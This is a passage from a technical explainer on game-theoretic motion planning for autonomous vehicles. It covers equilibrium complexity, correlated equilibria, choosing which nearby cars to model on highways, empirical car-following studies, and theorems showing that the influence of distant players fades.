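The theorem measures running time relative to the size of the payoff table, which lists every player's payoff for every combination of choices. This table grows exponentially with the number of players. If each car has five options, the table contains 2 × 5² = 50 numbers for two cars, 2,500 for four and about 98 million for ten. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the table can therefore still be too slow for ten cars.

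Writing out the table is often unnecessary. The cost formula for N agents adds up one shared-cost term for each other agent. If each term depends only on the two cars concerned, 2,250 numbers describe all the shared costs among ten cars, which form 45 pairs. The game can still be hard to solve even with this short description. Daskalakis and colleagues found that the problem remains PPAD-complete when each player has two options and directly interacts with at most three others.

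The theoretical evidence that extra players matter is better when a rough answer would do. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers plans from which no player can gain more than a given share of the payoff range by changing only their own plan. The best polynomial-time methods guarantee a share of about 31% for two players and 50% for three. As the number of players rises, the guarantees approach 100%, which is worthless. Even 31% is poor for driving, because if delays range from 0 to 50 seconds, a driver might still save more than 15 seconds by changing plan.

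Deng and colleagues showed that this decline is unavoidable if a conjecture called PPAD-ETH is true. For any share below 100%, there is some number of players at which no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee that share in every game. PPAD-ETH is separate from the better-known exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026 with a faster algorithm for k-SAT, a family of logic problems. Lance Fortnow notes in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general. Deng and colleagues add that its savings are too small to contradict PPAD-ETH. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete whether or not either hypothesis is true.

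### Letting a coordinator choose

The computation can become much easier if an outside coordinator guides the players. In a correlated equilibrium, the coordinator draws an outcome at random and tells each player only its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. A traffic light is an example. In the merge, the coordinator could toss a coin to decide whether the ego vehicle merges and B yields, or the ego vehicle waits and B holds. If the ego vehicle is told to merge, it knows that B has been told to yield, so obeying is best. The same reasoning works for the other instructions. The vehicles never collide, and the average cost is 2.5 seconds for the ego vehicle and 1 second for B, half of each one's cost when they randomise independently.

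The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. For example, a driver told to merge has no reason to wait if

$$0\cdot p_{\text{merge, yield}}+50\cdot p_{\text{merge, hold}}\;\le\;5\cdot p_{\text{merge, yield}}+5\cdot p_{\text{merge, hold}}$$

A computer can solve such inequalities efficiently by linear programming. A Nash equilibrium also requires the drivers to choose independently, so each outcome's probability must be the product of the probabilities of the two drivers' choices, which makes the problem nonlinear.

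The number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of players, and so does the number of unknowns. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a polynomial-time method that avoids this problem in 2008. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the method's two conditions. It must be possible to compute expected payoffs quickly when players randomise independently, and each player's list of options must be reasonably short relative to the description of the game. Ten cars with pairwise costs and a short menu of candidate paths meet both conditions.

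Cars that can steer and accelerate freely have a very large set of possible plans. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that in such games even an approximate correlated equilibrium can be PPAD-hard to find, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PPAD. This holds for two players who each choose a list of numbers between 0 and 1, where each player's payoff is quadratic in their own choice. The difficulty grows with the length of the list. A driving plan is also a list of numbers, with a steering angle and an acceleration for each step, although the payoffs in driving may be much better behaved than those in the proof.

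It also matters when players receive their instructions. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), by Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, studies games that move from state to state. One example is a traffic coordinator that gives each automated vehicle its complete routing policy before departure. Seeing the whole policy can tempt a vehicle to disobey. In a numerical example from the paper, a player can take a payoff of 1.25 now or continue to a stage that pays 2 or 1 with equal chance. Continuing is worth 1.5 on average, but a player who already knows that its instructions lead to 1 will take the 1.25. The paper gives a method for finding equilibria in which players have no incentive to disobey even after seeing their whole policy. The method is efficient when the number of players is fixed, but its running time grows exponentially with that number.

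### Learning without listing joint actions

V-learning avoids part of the exponential growth by having each agent learn separately. Agents play the game over and over, and each one estimates how good each state is for itself, without storing a value for every combination of everybody's actions. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, proved that the agents reach an approximate correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to

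$$\frac{H^5\,S\,A^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of time steps, S is the number of states, A is the largest number of actions available to any one agent, and ε is the allowed error. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, but A is only 10.

The formula still includes the number of states. On the grid described earlier, each extra car multiplied the joint actions by 5 and the states by 10,000, so V-learning removes only the smaller factor. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) extends the approach to function approximation, in which a function with adjustable parameters replaces the table of states. This could help if a fairly simple function captures how good a traffic situation is for each driver.

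V-learning also doesn't produce what the merging car needs. It learns instructions for agents who receive them one step at a time, so an agent may still be tempted to deviate, as in the routing example. The agents must also share a source of randomness, but a human driver in the next lane has learned nothing from the simulation and receives no signal from it.

### When each agent sees only part of the scene

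All these results assume that every agent can see the full state. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein, 2002) studies agents that share a goal but each make their own partial observations. It proves that planning for such a team over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP contains problems whose proposed solutions may take exponential time to check, and NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Planning for the team is hard partly because a plan has to cover every series of observations an agent might make. With three possible observations per step, there are 59,049 possible series after ten steps.

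### What a smaller neighbour set changes

The table shows how the counts fall when the planner includes fewer cars. The intentions column is based on three manoeuvres per car, and the payoff column is based on five options.

| Cars in the game | Orders through one point | Orders from two equal lanes | Combinations of intentions | Numbers in the payoff table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 155 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |
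| 10 | 3,628,800 | 252 | 59,049 | 98 million |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 81 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 50 |

With the ego vehicle and three neighbours, a planner can list and compare all 24 orders, which it could never do for thirty cars. A small neighbour set therefore avoids the combinatorial explosion in orders, intentions and payoff entries.

Leaving cars out doesn't remove the difficulties that two cars already have. The ego vehicle and B can still choose different equilibria or misjudge each other's objectives. The PPAD-completeness result and the one by Bernstein and colleagues also apply to two agents, so shortening the horizon or limiting each car to a few paths does more to reduce that computational difficulty than leaving cars out.

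Small neighbour sets can also make it harder for cars to agree. Chahine and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 plans with agents 2, 3, 4 and 9, while agent 2 plans with 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. They are solving different games, so they may expect different outcomes even if they use the same solver and know each other's cost functions exactly. Liu, Tseng and colleagues warn that planning with one other car at a time can make a car too cautious or even cause deadlock. If four cars reach a crossroads together and each gives way to the car on its right, none of them moves, even though every pair has a sensible arrangement.

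## The case for modelling only nearby vehicles on a highway

A local game with a few neighbours is small enough to solve, but the solution is only useful if the cars outside the game would have made little difference to the plan. On a highway there are good reasons to expect this. Chahine and colleagues give the short version: the geometry of the road and the rules of driving ensure that the closest vehicles are generally the most important. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

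1. Lanes limit which cars can reach each other. Two cars going the same way can collide only if they share a lane or one of them moves towards the other's lane.
2. The car ahead screens off the cars beyond it. The ego vehicle can't hit the second car ahead while another car is in between.
3. Cars going the same way have similar speeds, so a distant car takes a long time to arrive.
4. A plan covers only a few seconds, and a car that can't arrive in that time can't get in the way.
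5. The planner starts again about ten times a second, so it can add a newcomer to the game once it comes close.

Because cars on a highway travel at similar speeds and the planning horizon is short, a car beyond a certain distance can't cause a collision within that horizon. Lanes and screening by nearer cars reduce the number of cars that matter within that distance.

### How far away a car can matter

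Suppose there is a gap d between two cars going the same way, and their speeds differ by Δv. They can come into conflict within the next T seconds only if

$$d\;\le\;\Delta v\,T+m$$

where m is a safety margin. With a five-second plan, a speed difference of 10 metres per second and a margin of 10 metres, the reach is 60 metres. That is a fairly large speed difference, such as the ego vehicle at 90 km/h and somebody overtaking at 126.

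A busy highway that is still flowing might have 25 cars per kilometre in each lane, or one every 40 metres. With three lanes, the stretch from 60 metres behind the ego vehicle to 60 metres ahead would contain 2 × 60 × 3 × 0.025 = 9 other cars. About six of these are direct neighbours (the nearest car ahead and the nearest behind in each lane), and the other three are the next cars beyond them.

A game with six neighbours has seven players, including the planner's own car, and under the cubic rule it takes about 1/87 of the computation of a game that includes all thirty vehicles in sensor range. If planning for eight cars takes 200 milliseconds, as in the model-car races of 2026, planning for seven should take about 130 and for ten about 390. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, it matters a great deal whether the planner can leave out the cars that are second in line.

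The estimate of nine cars depends on the traffic. The table repeats the calculation for other conditions, with the same horizon and margin.

| Traffic on three lanes | Cars per km per lane | Distance closed in 5 s | Reach | Cars within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowing, speeds differ by 10 m/s | 25 | 50 m | 60 m | 9 |
| Flowing, one car makes an emergency stop | 25 | 86 m | 96 m | 14 |
| Light, truck at 80 km/h and car at 180 km/h | 10 | 139 m | 149 m | 9 |
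| Jammed, speeds differ by 2 m/s | 100 | 10 m | 20 m | 12 |
| Jammed, speeds differ by 6 m/s | 100 | 30 m | 40 m | 24 |

Cars travel at similar speeds only until one brakes hard. Within five seconds, a car braking at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s stops after 39 metres, while one that keeps its speed covers 125 metres. The estimate is much worse on an ordinary two-way road, where two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 25 m/s, have a reach of 260 metres.

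Cars in a jam are packed closely together but move slowly, and the lower speeds don't necessarily offset the higher density. If density rises fourfold, the reach has to shrink to 15 metres to keep the count at nine, which allows a speed difference of only 1 m/s. The 10-metre margin is generous at walking pace, and cutting it to 3 metres reduces the count in the 2 m/s case from 12 cars to 8. But when cars doing 20 km/h come up behind stationary ones, there may be two dozen cars within reach. Chahine and colleagues make a similar point about crowded scenes, where including everybody within a fixed radius can still require too much computation. The number of direct neighbours stays at six throughout, so in a jam the planner depends mostly on screening to keep the game small.

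Adding vehicles to the model only when they come within reach works well for ordinary following. A car that closes at 10 m/s comes within reach at 60 metres. If the ego vehicle is the faster of the two, it loses nothing by ignoring the slower car until then, because it can match the slower car's speed by braking gently at 2 m/s² for five seconds, which uses 25 metres of the gap.

The ego vehicle has less room to change its plan when merging. At 25 m/s, it needs 156 metres to stop at that gentle rate, but it has only 150 metres of slip road. If it chooses a gap and then detects that a car it had ignored is about to fill that gap, it may have to brake hard or find another at short notice.

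### Looking past the car ahead

If the planner knew the path of the car ahead for the next five seconds, and that car stayed in its lane, the planner could ignore the cars in front of it without losing accuracy, because they can't affect the ego vehicle directly. But the planner has to predict that path, which depends on how the driver ahead reacts to the traffic further on.

Suppose that every driver responds only to the car directly in front, with a reaction time of 1.36 seconds. If the fourth car ahead of the ego vehicle brakes, the third responds after 1.36 seconds, the second after 2.7 and the nearest after 4.1, which is within the five-second plan. The fourth car can therefore affect the plan even though, at 25 cars per kilometre, it is 160 metres away, far outside the 60-metre reach and much too far away to hit.

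The reaction time comes from Hoogendoorn and Ossen (2006), in *Empirical Analysis of Two-Leader Car-Following Behavior*, who tested whether drivers respond only to the car in front. They filmed about 500 metres of the three-lane A15 motorway near Rotterdam from a helicopter in heavy afternoon congestion, when the average speed was 5.7 m/s. For each driver they fitted the equation

$$a(t)=\kappa_1\,\Delta v_1(t-T_r)+\kappa_2\,\Delta v_2(t-T_r)$$

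Here $a$ is the driver's acceleration, $T_r$ is the reaction time, and $\Delta v_1$ and $\Delta v_2$ are the speeds of the first and second cars ahead relative to the driver's own. The numbers $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how strongly the driver responds to each. If the second car affected the driver only through its effect on the first, $\kappa_2$ would be zero.

Across 518 groups of three vehicles, drivers responded on average about half as strongly to the relative speed of the second car ahead as to that of the first, with a coefficient of 0.087 compared with 0.180 for $\kappa_1$. So if the second car ahead is 2 m/s slower than the driver, the driver brakes by an extra 0.17 m/s² about a second and a half later, even if the car in between has not slowed down. Some drivers responded more strongly to the second car than to the first.

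Hoogendoorn and Ossen tested whether the second car might only appear to matter because the first car reacts to it. When they ran their method on simulated drivers who watched only one car, it gave values of $\kappa_2$ close to zero, although the errors grew as they added noise. The real data also fit the idea that drivers respond to what they can see. The response to the second vehicle was 0.054 behind a truck, which blocks the view, compared with 0.094 behind a car. Truck drivers, who sit higher, gave more of their total response to the second vehicle than car drivers did.

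Still, adding the second car reduced the error in predicted acceleration by only 9% on average, so most of the useful information comes from the first car. The sample is also limited to slow traffic and to groups that stayed together for at least 15 seconds, which excludes drivers who changed lanes or had another car cut in.

The evidence is less direct at higher speeds. *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* reports that the most common time gap between cars in dense traffic on German freeways is 0.9 to 1 second, about the same as a typical reaction time, and that some drivers leave only 0.3 seconds. The paper argues that nobody could drive safely this close by watching only the car in front, so drivers must be looking further ahead. Risk-taking may explain the 0.3-second gaps, but it less easily explains the most common ones.

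Drivers also differ in how they respond to the cars ahead. In *Properties of a microscopic heterogeneous multi-anticipative traffic flow model*, Hoogendoorn, Ossen and Schreuder found that no single type of model described how drivers respond to several cars ahead, and that even drivers who fitted the same type differed greatly. *Interactive Car-Following* (2023) considers drivers who don't respond even to the car directly in front. It measures the strength of an interaction by how much the leading car's actions change the probabilities of the follower's reactions, so that a controller can switch its behaviour when the interaction is weak.

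These findings weaken the case for ignoring the second car ahead, but they don't show that the planner has to model it as a player in a game. A game is useful when the ego vehicle's plan changes what the other driver does, and Hoogendoorn and Ossen note the general belief that drivers respond very little to the traffic behind them. If that is right, the planner can forecast the second car's path without a game and use the forecast to better predict the first car, which is following it.

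### How planners have used the argument

In an influential example, *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) used recordings of US Highway 101 to predict how human drivers would move when merging into congested traffic. In the merge they describe in detail, they treat two cars as players and fifty others as obstacles. The merging driver and the driver they want to get in front of are both selfish at first, and no gap opens. A few seconds later the second driver drops back and lets the first one in, then closes the gap again.

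Their model represents this change of attitude with an angle φ for each driver, which sets the weight on the driver's own reward and on the other driver's:

$$g_1=\cos(\varphi_1)\,r_1+\sin(\varphi_1)\,r_2$$

At φ = 0 the driver cares only about their own reward $r_1$, and at 45° they care equally about both rewards. The software estimates the angle φ by finding the value that best explains the driver's recent motion.

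The model was tested on 92 merges against a baseline in which each driver plans around the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. The game with purely selfish drivers reduced the mean squared error in predicted position by about 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each merge reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. Most of the benefit came from working out how cooperative the drivers were. The comparison doesn't include games with more players, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses by treating the other fifty cars as obstacles.

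An appendix to the paper comes closer to testing this. Chahine and colleagues report that it limits the game to four neighbours, and justifies the limit with driving tests and a calculation carried out afterwards. The calculation uses second derivatives, collected in a matrix called a Hessian:

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 J^i}{\partial u^i\,\partial u^j}$$

This measures how much a small change in agent j's actions would alter the best actions for agent i. It plays the same role as the off-diagonal blocks in the Newton system described earlier, so the solver could treat a car with a small Hessian norm (the overall size of the matrix) almost separately. Researchers have since used this norm to rank neighbours.

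A small norm is some evidence that a car can be left out, but the norm depends partly on how the designer wrote the cost function. If the penalty for being close falls with the square of the distance, its second derivative with respect to the two positions falls with the fourth power, so the norm for a car at 80 metres is only a sixteenth of the norm for one at 40. Schwarting and colleagues learned their rewards from real driving, which makes the check less circular. The check still covers only direct effects and small changes around the computed plan. The fourth car ahead in the braking example could have a norm near zero, because it affects the ego vehicle only through the three cars in between.

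*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds screening into the cost function. Two vehicles belong to the same stream if their headings differ by less than 30° and they are no more than 3.5 metres apart sideways. A driver keeps a gap only to the nearest vehicle ahead in the same stream, but tries to avoid conflicts with every vehicle in other streams. A separate penalty stops any two vehicles from overlapping.

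They fitted the model to 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. Given only a vehicle's route, the model had an average position error of 7.42 metres on 96 unseen vehicles. In cross-validation, the game was 0.33 metres more accurate than a version in which each driver planned independently. That gain is small, like the 5% gain from the game with selfish drivers on the highway. Even the closest vehicles may have little effect on a car's path for much of a drive. But an average over the whole path can also hide a few seconds in which another driver's reaction decides who goes first.

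Most of the argument for modelling only nearby vehicles depends on roads. Chahine and colleagues call it "highly questionable" for quadrotors, small four-rotor aircraft that can approach each other from any direction. One aircraft doesn't block another, because the second can fly over or under it. The number within reach also grows faster with distance. Doubling the reach doubles the number of vehicles on a highway, but in open air it multiplies the number of aircraft by eight if they are spread evenly.

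### Which road users people think matter

Human drivers manage with limited attention. Qiu and colleagues cite several studies of drivers' attention as evidence that people find it difficult to monitor every surrounding vehicle at once in dense traffic, and conclude that a well-chosen subset is often enough for safe interaction. This is encouraging, but human drivers crash, and they rely on others to notice their mistakes. A driver who watches one car at a time may also check many cars in five seconds. Qiu and colleagues' own planner provides more direct evidence. It typically leaves out 50% to 75% of the players and still performs well compared with the full game. They tested it in simulations and on recordings of pedestrians.

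For *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues had people watch 20-second clips from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recordings made by self-driving cars. The labellers marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the self-driving car at any point, and were supposed to include any they were unsure about. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if any of them chose it.

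Even with these generous rules, only 13% of agents were causal on average, or about four in a scene with thirty agents, and the share was below 30% in 93% of scenes. Probably even fewer matter during one five-second plan, since the labels cover the whole clip. But the share could be much higher on a highway, because many of the agents in these scenes were parked cars or people on the pavement, and a highway has few of either.

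The labels support using distance as a rough guide to which agents are causal. Causal agents were 28.4 metres from the self-driving car on average, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents. Cyclists were the type of road user most likely to be causal, perhaps because they share the road with cars but don't always keep to its boundaries.

The labels can't be evidence for screening, however, because the labelling already assumed it. Roelofs and colleagues didn't expect the labellers to follow chains of influence. If the self-driving car was behind a queue of five cars, they expected the labellers to mark only the last car in the queue, even though braking at the front could eventually slow everybody down.

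The group then deleted agents from the recordings and checked how much forecasts of the self-driving car's path changed. Each forecasting model produced six candidate paths, and the error was the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six. If the deleted agents had no influence, a good model should give the same forecast without them.

Deleting all the non-causal agents changed the forecasts considerably, shifting the error by 25% to 38% of its original size, or 0.07 to 0.23 metres. The error changed very little in most scenes, but it changed by more than a metre in a few and by as much as 8 metres in some. It rose in some scenes and fell in others. With one model, the forecast improved in 43% of scenes.

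Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models had learned misleading patterns, such as using other vehicles instead of the map to work out where the road goes, so the result doesn't mean that drivers were responding to distant cars. Deleting many agents also produces unusually empty scenes. When the researchers deleted only as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones, the average shift fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the causal agents, which people had picked out, produced an average shift of 0.145 metres, nearly three times as large. For a planner with a learned forecaster, the sensible precaution is to leave distant cars out of the game but keep them in the forecaster's input.

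*Causal Agents* defines a non-causal agent as one whose removal wouldn't change the self-driving car's path. By this definition, if two pedestrians block the road together, neither is causal, because removing one leaves the other in the way. Labellers would presumably mark both as causal anyway. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) notes that people judge agents one at a time but the deletion test removes them in groups, which may reveal effects that nobody noticed individually. A planner that leaves out twenty cars, each harmless by itself, may likewise miss their combined effect.

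### Measuring interaction from recorded motion

Other researchers look for interaction in how cars move. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) analysed six datasets of real traffic. They identified pairs of vehicles whose paths could bring them into conflict and kept those in which at least one vehicle changed speed by much more than it usually did. They then compared when each vehicle began to depart from the speed expected for its route.

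One of the datasets, highD, contains drone recordings of German highways and yielded 1,387 interactions. Of these, 1,324 (95%) involved one car following another in the same lane. The other 63 were merges, in which one car moved towards another's lane. This fits the claim that which cars interact depends on their lanes, but the definitions partly guarantee that result, because two cars side by side that stay in their lanes don't count as interacting, even if one driver slows down because the other is drifting.

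The timing of speed changes also raises a problem for screening. In 51% of the highway following events, the two cars changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other. The Rotterdam drivers took more than three times as long to react, although they were in slower traffic. If a follower changes speed that quickly, the leader probably isn't the cause. Both drivers may have seen the same thing further ahead, such as a third car braking. Across all six datasets, about 64% of the responses that Li and colleagues detected also came within 0.4 seconds. Errors in detecting when a speed change begins could explain some of these, but one would expect this pattern if drivers look past the car in front.

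Li and colleagues also report an average response probability of 41%, and 48% on the German highways. The calculation includes only cases in which the second car responded after the first one changed speed, or had already changed speed itself. It excludes cars that never responded, so these figures don't measure how often drivers ignore each other.

When one highway car did change speed clearly before the other, the order stayed the same for the rest of the interaction in 98% of following events and 97% of merges. This supports simple models of a line of traffic, in which each car responds to the one ahead and the roles don't swap. Li and colleagues caution that we can't tell from timing alone what drivers knew or wanted, or whether they were playing anything like a game.

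All of these results concern pairs of cars. *InterHub* (2024), a dataset of interactions drawn from traffic recordings, defines interactions to allow any number of participants, on the grounds that they are not confined to pairs. Choosing a neighbour set requires knowing how many cars matter at the same time, which pairwise statistics can't show.

*Quantitative Identification of Strong-Interaction Vehicles in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a Vehicle Interaction Level, which measures how much one vehicle constrains another's behaviour. A threshold of 0.2 best separated vehicles that behaved differently. The measure distinguished strong from weak interactions better than measures based on distance or risk, and using it improved trajectory prediction. This supports modelling a few strongly interacting cars, but it suggests that the closest cars are not always the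 right ones to model.

### Events too rare to appear in the recordings

The case rests mostly on evidence from ordinary traffic, which a planner can handle well and still be dangerous. Even if a planner that modelled only a few nearby vehicles had driven all 92 of the merges studied by Schwarting and colleagues without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.3%, or one merge in thirty. This follows from a standard statistical rule that puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures.

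Human drivers do far better. Schwarting and colleagues cite more than 450,000 accidents involving lane changes or merges in the United States in 2015. If 200 million drivers each made just one such manoeuvre a day, they would make about 73 billion a year, with one accident for every 160,000 manoeuvres. To show that a planner is at least that safe, researchers would need nearly half a million merges in a row without an accident.

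More ordinary recordings would still not be enough to establish which cars a planner needs to model, because they show only what each car actually did. If a car stays in the next lane for the whole clip, a labeller can reasonably call it irrelevant, but the planner has to include or exclude that car before it is clear that the car will stay there. Researchers can simulate the car swerving or braking instead, and compare the plans made with and without it in the game.

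## How far one agent's influence travels

A car can change the ego vehicle's plan without coming near it, as the fourth car ahead did in the earlier braking example. A planner that models only its direct neighbours relies on this influence fading as it passes from car to car. Several theorems give conditions under which the influence fades.

The theorems use an interaction graph, in which each agent is a point and two agents are linked if one's choice directly affects the other's cost. Distance on the graph is measured in links, not metres. If each driver watches only the car ahead, the fourth car ahead is four links away whether traffic is jammed or flowing.

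### Games on a graph

Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) introduced graphical games in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*. In these games, each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the actions of its neighbours on a graph, which makes the game much shorter to write down. With 20 agents and 5 actions each, one agent's full payoff table has 5²⁰ entries, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. If each agent has only 4 neighbours, each table has 5⁵ = 3,125 entries, and all 20 tables together have 62,500.

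All 20 agents are still in the game, however. Kearns and colleagues point out that one player's action can affect everybody, but its effect spreads only from neighbour to neighbour.

They also found an efficient way to solve games on graphs without loops, such as a single line of cars. The computer starts at one end and lists the first car's best replies to each strategy of the second. For each strategy of the third car, it then lists the second car's strategies that are best replies to both neighbours, using only pairs from the first list. At the far end, it picks a best reply for the last car that is consistent with the lists, then works back along the line to read off the other cars' strategies. If the computer rounds the strategies to a grid, it finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

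Traffic in several lanes creates loops in the graph of interactions between cars, and having few links per car is then not enough to make an equilibrium easy to find. According to *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, finding an equilibrium takes polynomial time on paths and cycles but is PPAD-complete on some long, narrow graphs, which is roughly the shape of a multi-lane road.

The problem remains hard even if a rough answer is acceptable. In games with two actions per player, if everybody chooses by tossing a coin, nobody can gain more than half the payoff range by changing strategy. For example, if delays range from 0 to 50 seconds, a driver might still be able to save 25 seconds. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on this half-range bound is PPAD-complete.

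Driving costs are usually sums over pairs of cars, which is a more restricted case. Rubinstein (2014) proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that even in this case, with at most three neighbours per player, finding an equilibrium to within some small fixed error is PPAD-complete. Deligkas and colleagues cite a later result that puts this error at 1/48 of the payoff range, or about one second on the same scale.

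These worst cases don't show whether distant agents matter. Planning for a single line of cars is easy, but a disturbance might still travel the whole line.

### How quickly a disturbance fades

Suppose each driver in a line wants to reach a certain position by the end of the plan and also wants to keep a gap g to the car ahead. Driver i minimises

$$\frac{w}{2}\big(x_i-x_i^{\text{target}}\big)^2+\frac{p}{2}\big(x_{i-1}-x_i-g\big)^2$$

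where $x_i$ is the driver's final position and $x_{i-1}$ is the final position of the car ahead. If the car ahead ends up one metre further back than expected, the driver's best reply is to end up r = p/(p + w) metres further back. The next driver passes on a fraction r of that, so after k links only $r^k$ of the disturbance is left.

| Fraction passed on (r) | Weight on the gap ÷ weight on the target | Links until less than 1% is left | Distance at 25 cars per km | Effect of a 10-metre disturbance two links away |
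|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 280 m | 2.5 m |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 13 | 520 m | 4.9 m |
| 0.9 | 9 | 44 | 1.8 km | 8.1 m |
| 0.99 | 99 | 459 | 18 km | 9.8 m |

If the sensors pick up thirty vehicles in three lanes, they cover only about five cars ahead and five behind in each lane. Even at r = 0.5, keeping the error below 1% would take more cars than that. A planner that models only a few neighbours must therefore accept a larger error or forecast the other cars well. The ego vehicle's error is a fraction of the forecast error for the cars left out, so halving the forecast error helps as much as adding one more link at r = 0.5, or six or seven at r = 0.9.

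In real traffic, reaction times also limit how far the effect of braking can spread in five seconds, but a Nash equilibrium does not include them. Each agent's plan is a best reply to the full plans of all the others, so in the model a change at any distance can alter the ego vehicle's first move.

On a line, there are at most two agents at each distance. If every agent instead links to three new ones, there are 3ᵏ agents at k links. Suppose an agent's effect is multiplied by r at each link. When all the agents at k links are disturbed equally, their effects add up to (3r)ᵏ, which shrinks with distance only if r is below one third. Highways are long and narrow, so the number of cars at each distance stays about the same, whereas in a crowded square the number of people grows with distance.

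If drivers overreact, r is greater than 1 and disturbances grow along the line, so adding more links doesn't help.

### Two theorems from 2026

Cirant and Redaelli (2026) proved a general result in *On the Unimportance of Distant Players in Sparse Stochastic Differential Network Games*. In these games, each player moves continuously with some random noise and minimises its own cost over a horizon T, using an open-loop strategy. The main assumptions are:

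- The graph is fixed, and each player's cost depends only on its own position and its neighbours' positions.
- Control effort is costly, and its cost curves upwards with a strength κ.
- Each player's cost also curves upwards in the player's own position, with a strength of at least K. This gives the player one clear best place to be.
- The coupling is bounded, so neighbours can shift a player's preferences only by a limited amount, measured by ℓ.

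For identical players with no separate cost at the end of the horizon, the theorem requires the ratio

$$\theta=\frac{\ell}{K+\kappa/(8T^2)}$$

to be below a threshold that depends on the graph. A short horizon makes this easier, but if K is large enough compared with ℓ, the condition holds for any horizon.

To build the reduced game, choose one player, keep everybody less than k links away, and assign arbitrary paths to the players exactly k links away. If the number of links per player is bounded and θ is small enough, then

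$$\int_0^T W_2(m_t,\hat m_t)^2\,dt\;\le\;C\,\gamma^{k}\sum_{j}S_j$$

Here $m_t$ and $\hat m_t$ are the probability distributions of the chosen player's position in the full and reduced games, and $W_2$ measures the distance between them. The sum is over the players k links away, and $S_j$ measures the size of player j's real and assigned positions. C depends on the costs, and γ is less than 1. So if k is large enough, the chosen player's plan will be nearly right even when the assigned paths are badly wrong, provided they are not extremely large.

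The proof compares the full and reduced games under the same random noise, so any difference comes from the changed players. The curvature assumptions imply that each player's squared deviation is at most θ times the sum of its neighbours' squared deviations. Cirant and Redaelli add these inequalities ring by ring, moving outwards from the chosen player. This shows that the total deviation in each ring is at most a fraction of the total in the next ring, and multiplying these fractions gives γᵏ.

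On a line where each player responds to both neighbours, the threshold for the coupling θ is ½. The fraction of the squared deviation that remains after each link settles at 0.5 when θ is 0.4, but at 0.9 when θ is 0.497, so a small increase in coupling near the threshold can greatly increase the number of players a planner needs to model. The deviation itself fades more slowly, with about 0.71 of it remaining after each link when θ is 0.4.

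Neuman and Tuschmann (2026) use a simpler argument in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*. Each player in their model responds to the average action of its neighbours. The number ρ is how strongly that average shifts a player's incentives, divided by how sharply the player's payoff curves around its best action. For a driver who watches only the car ahead, ρ equals r in the calculation above.

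If ρ is below 1, repeated best replies bring everyone closer to a single equilibrium. Each round carries information one link further and shrinks the remaining error by a factor of ρ. A local game that includes everyone within k links therefore gives the player at its centre an action within

$$2\rho^{k}M$$

of its action in the full game, where M is the largest allowed size of an action. To get within 1% of M, the planner needs 8 links at ρ = 0.5 and 51 at ρ = 0.9.

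The guarantee can greatly overestimate how many links are needed. Suppose the drivers in the line respond equally to the cars ahead and behind, and give each gap the same weight as their own target. Then ρ is 2/3, and the formula gives 14 links. Solving the equations directly shows that a disturbance shrinks to 38% of its previous size at each link, so it falls below 1% of its original size after five.

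Neuman and Tuschmann also address the earlier problem of cars that plan with different neighbour sets. If every player solves its own local game and carries out its own part, the combined plans form an approximate equilibrium of the full game, and the error again shrinks exponentially as k grows. The result requires payoffs that don't change too abruptly.

They also give a precise version of screening. If a planner knows the equilibrium actions of all the players on the boundary of a group, it can recover the actions inside the group exactly, without any information about players outside. In a single lane, knowing the true plans of one car ahead and one car behind is enough, but the planner has only forecasts of those plans.

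### Fading influence in networked control

Influence can also fade when agents share a goal. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies agents on a fixed graph that learn to maximise their average reward. In its traffic example, the agents are stretches of road rather than cars. The state of each stretch is the number of vehicles waiting to turn into each of the next stretches, and the actions control the signals.

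The agents learn a Q-function, which gives the expected long-run reward for taking an action in a given state. Rewards one step later count for only γ times as much, where γ is a discount factor below 1 (unrelated to the γ in the previous theorem). Qu and colleagues proved that if two situations differ only in states and actions more than k links away, agent i's Q-values differ by at most

$$c\,\rho^{\,k+1},\qquad \rho\le\gamma$$

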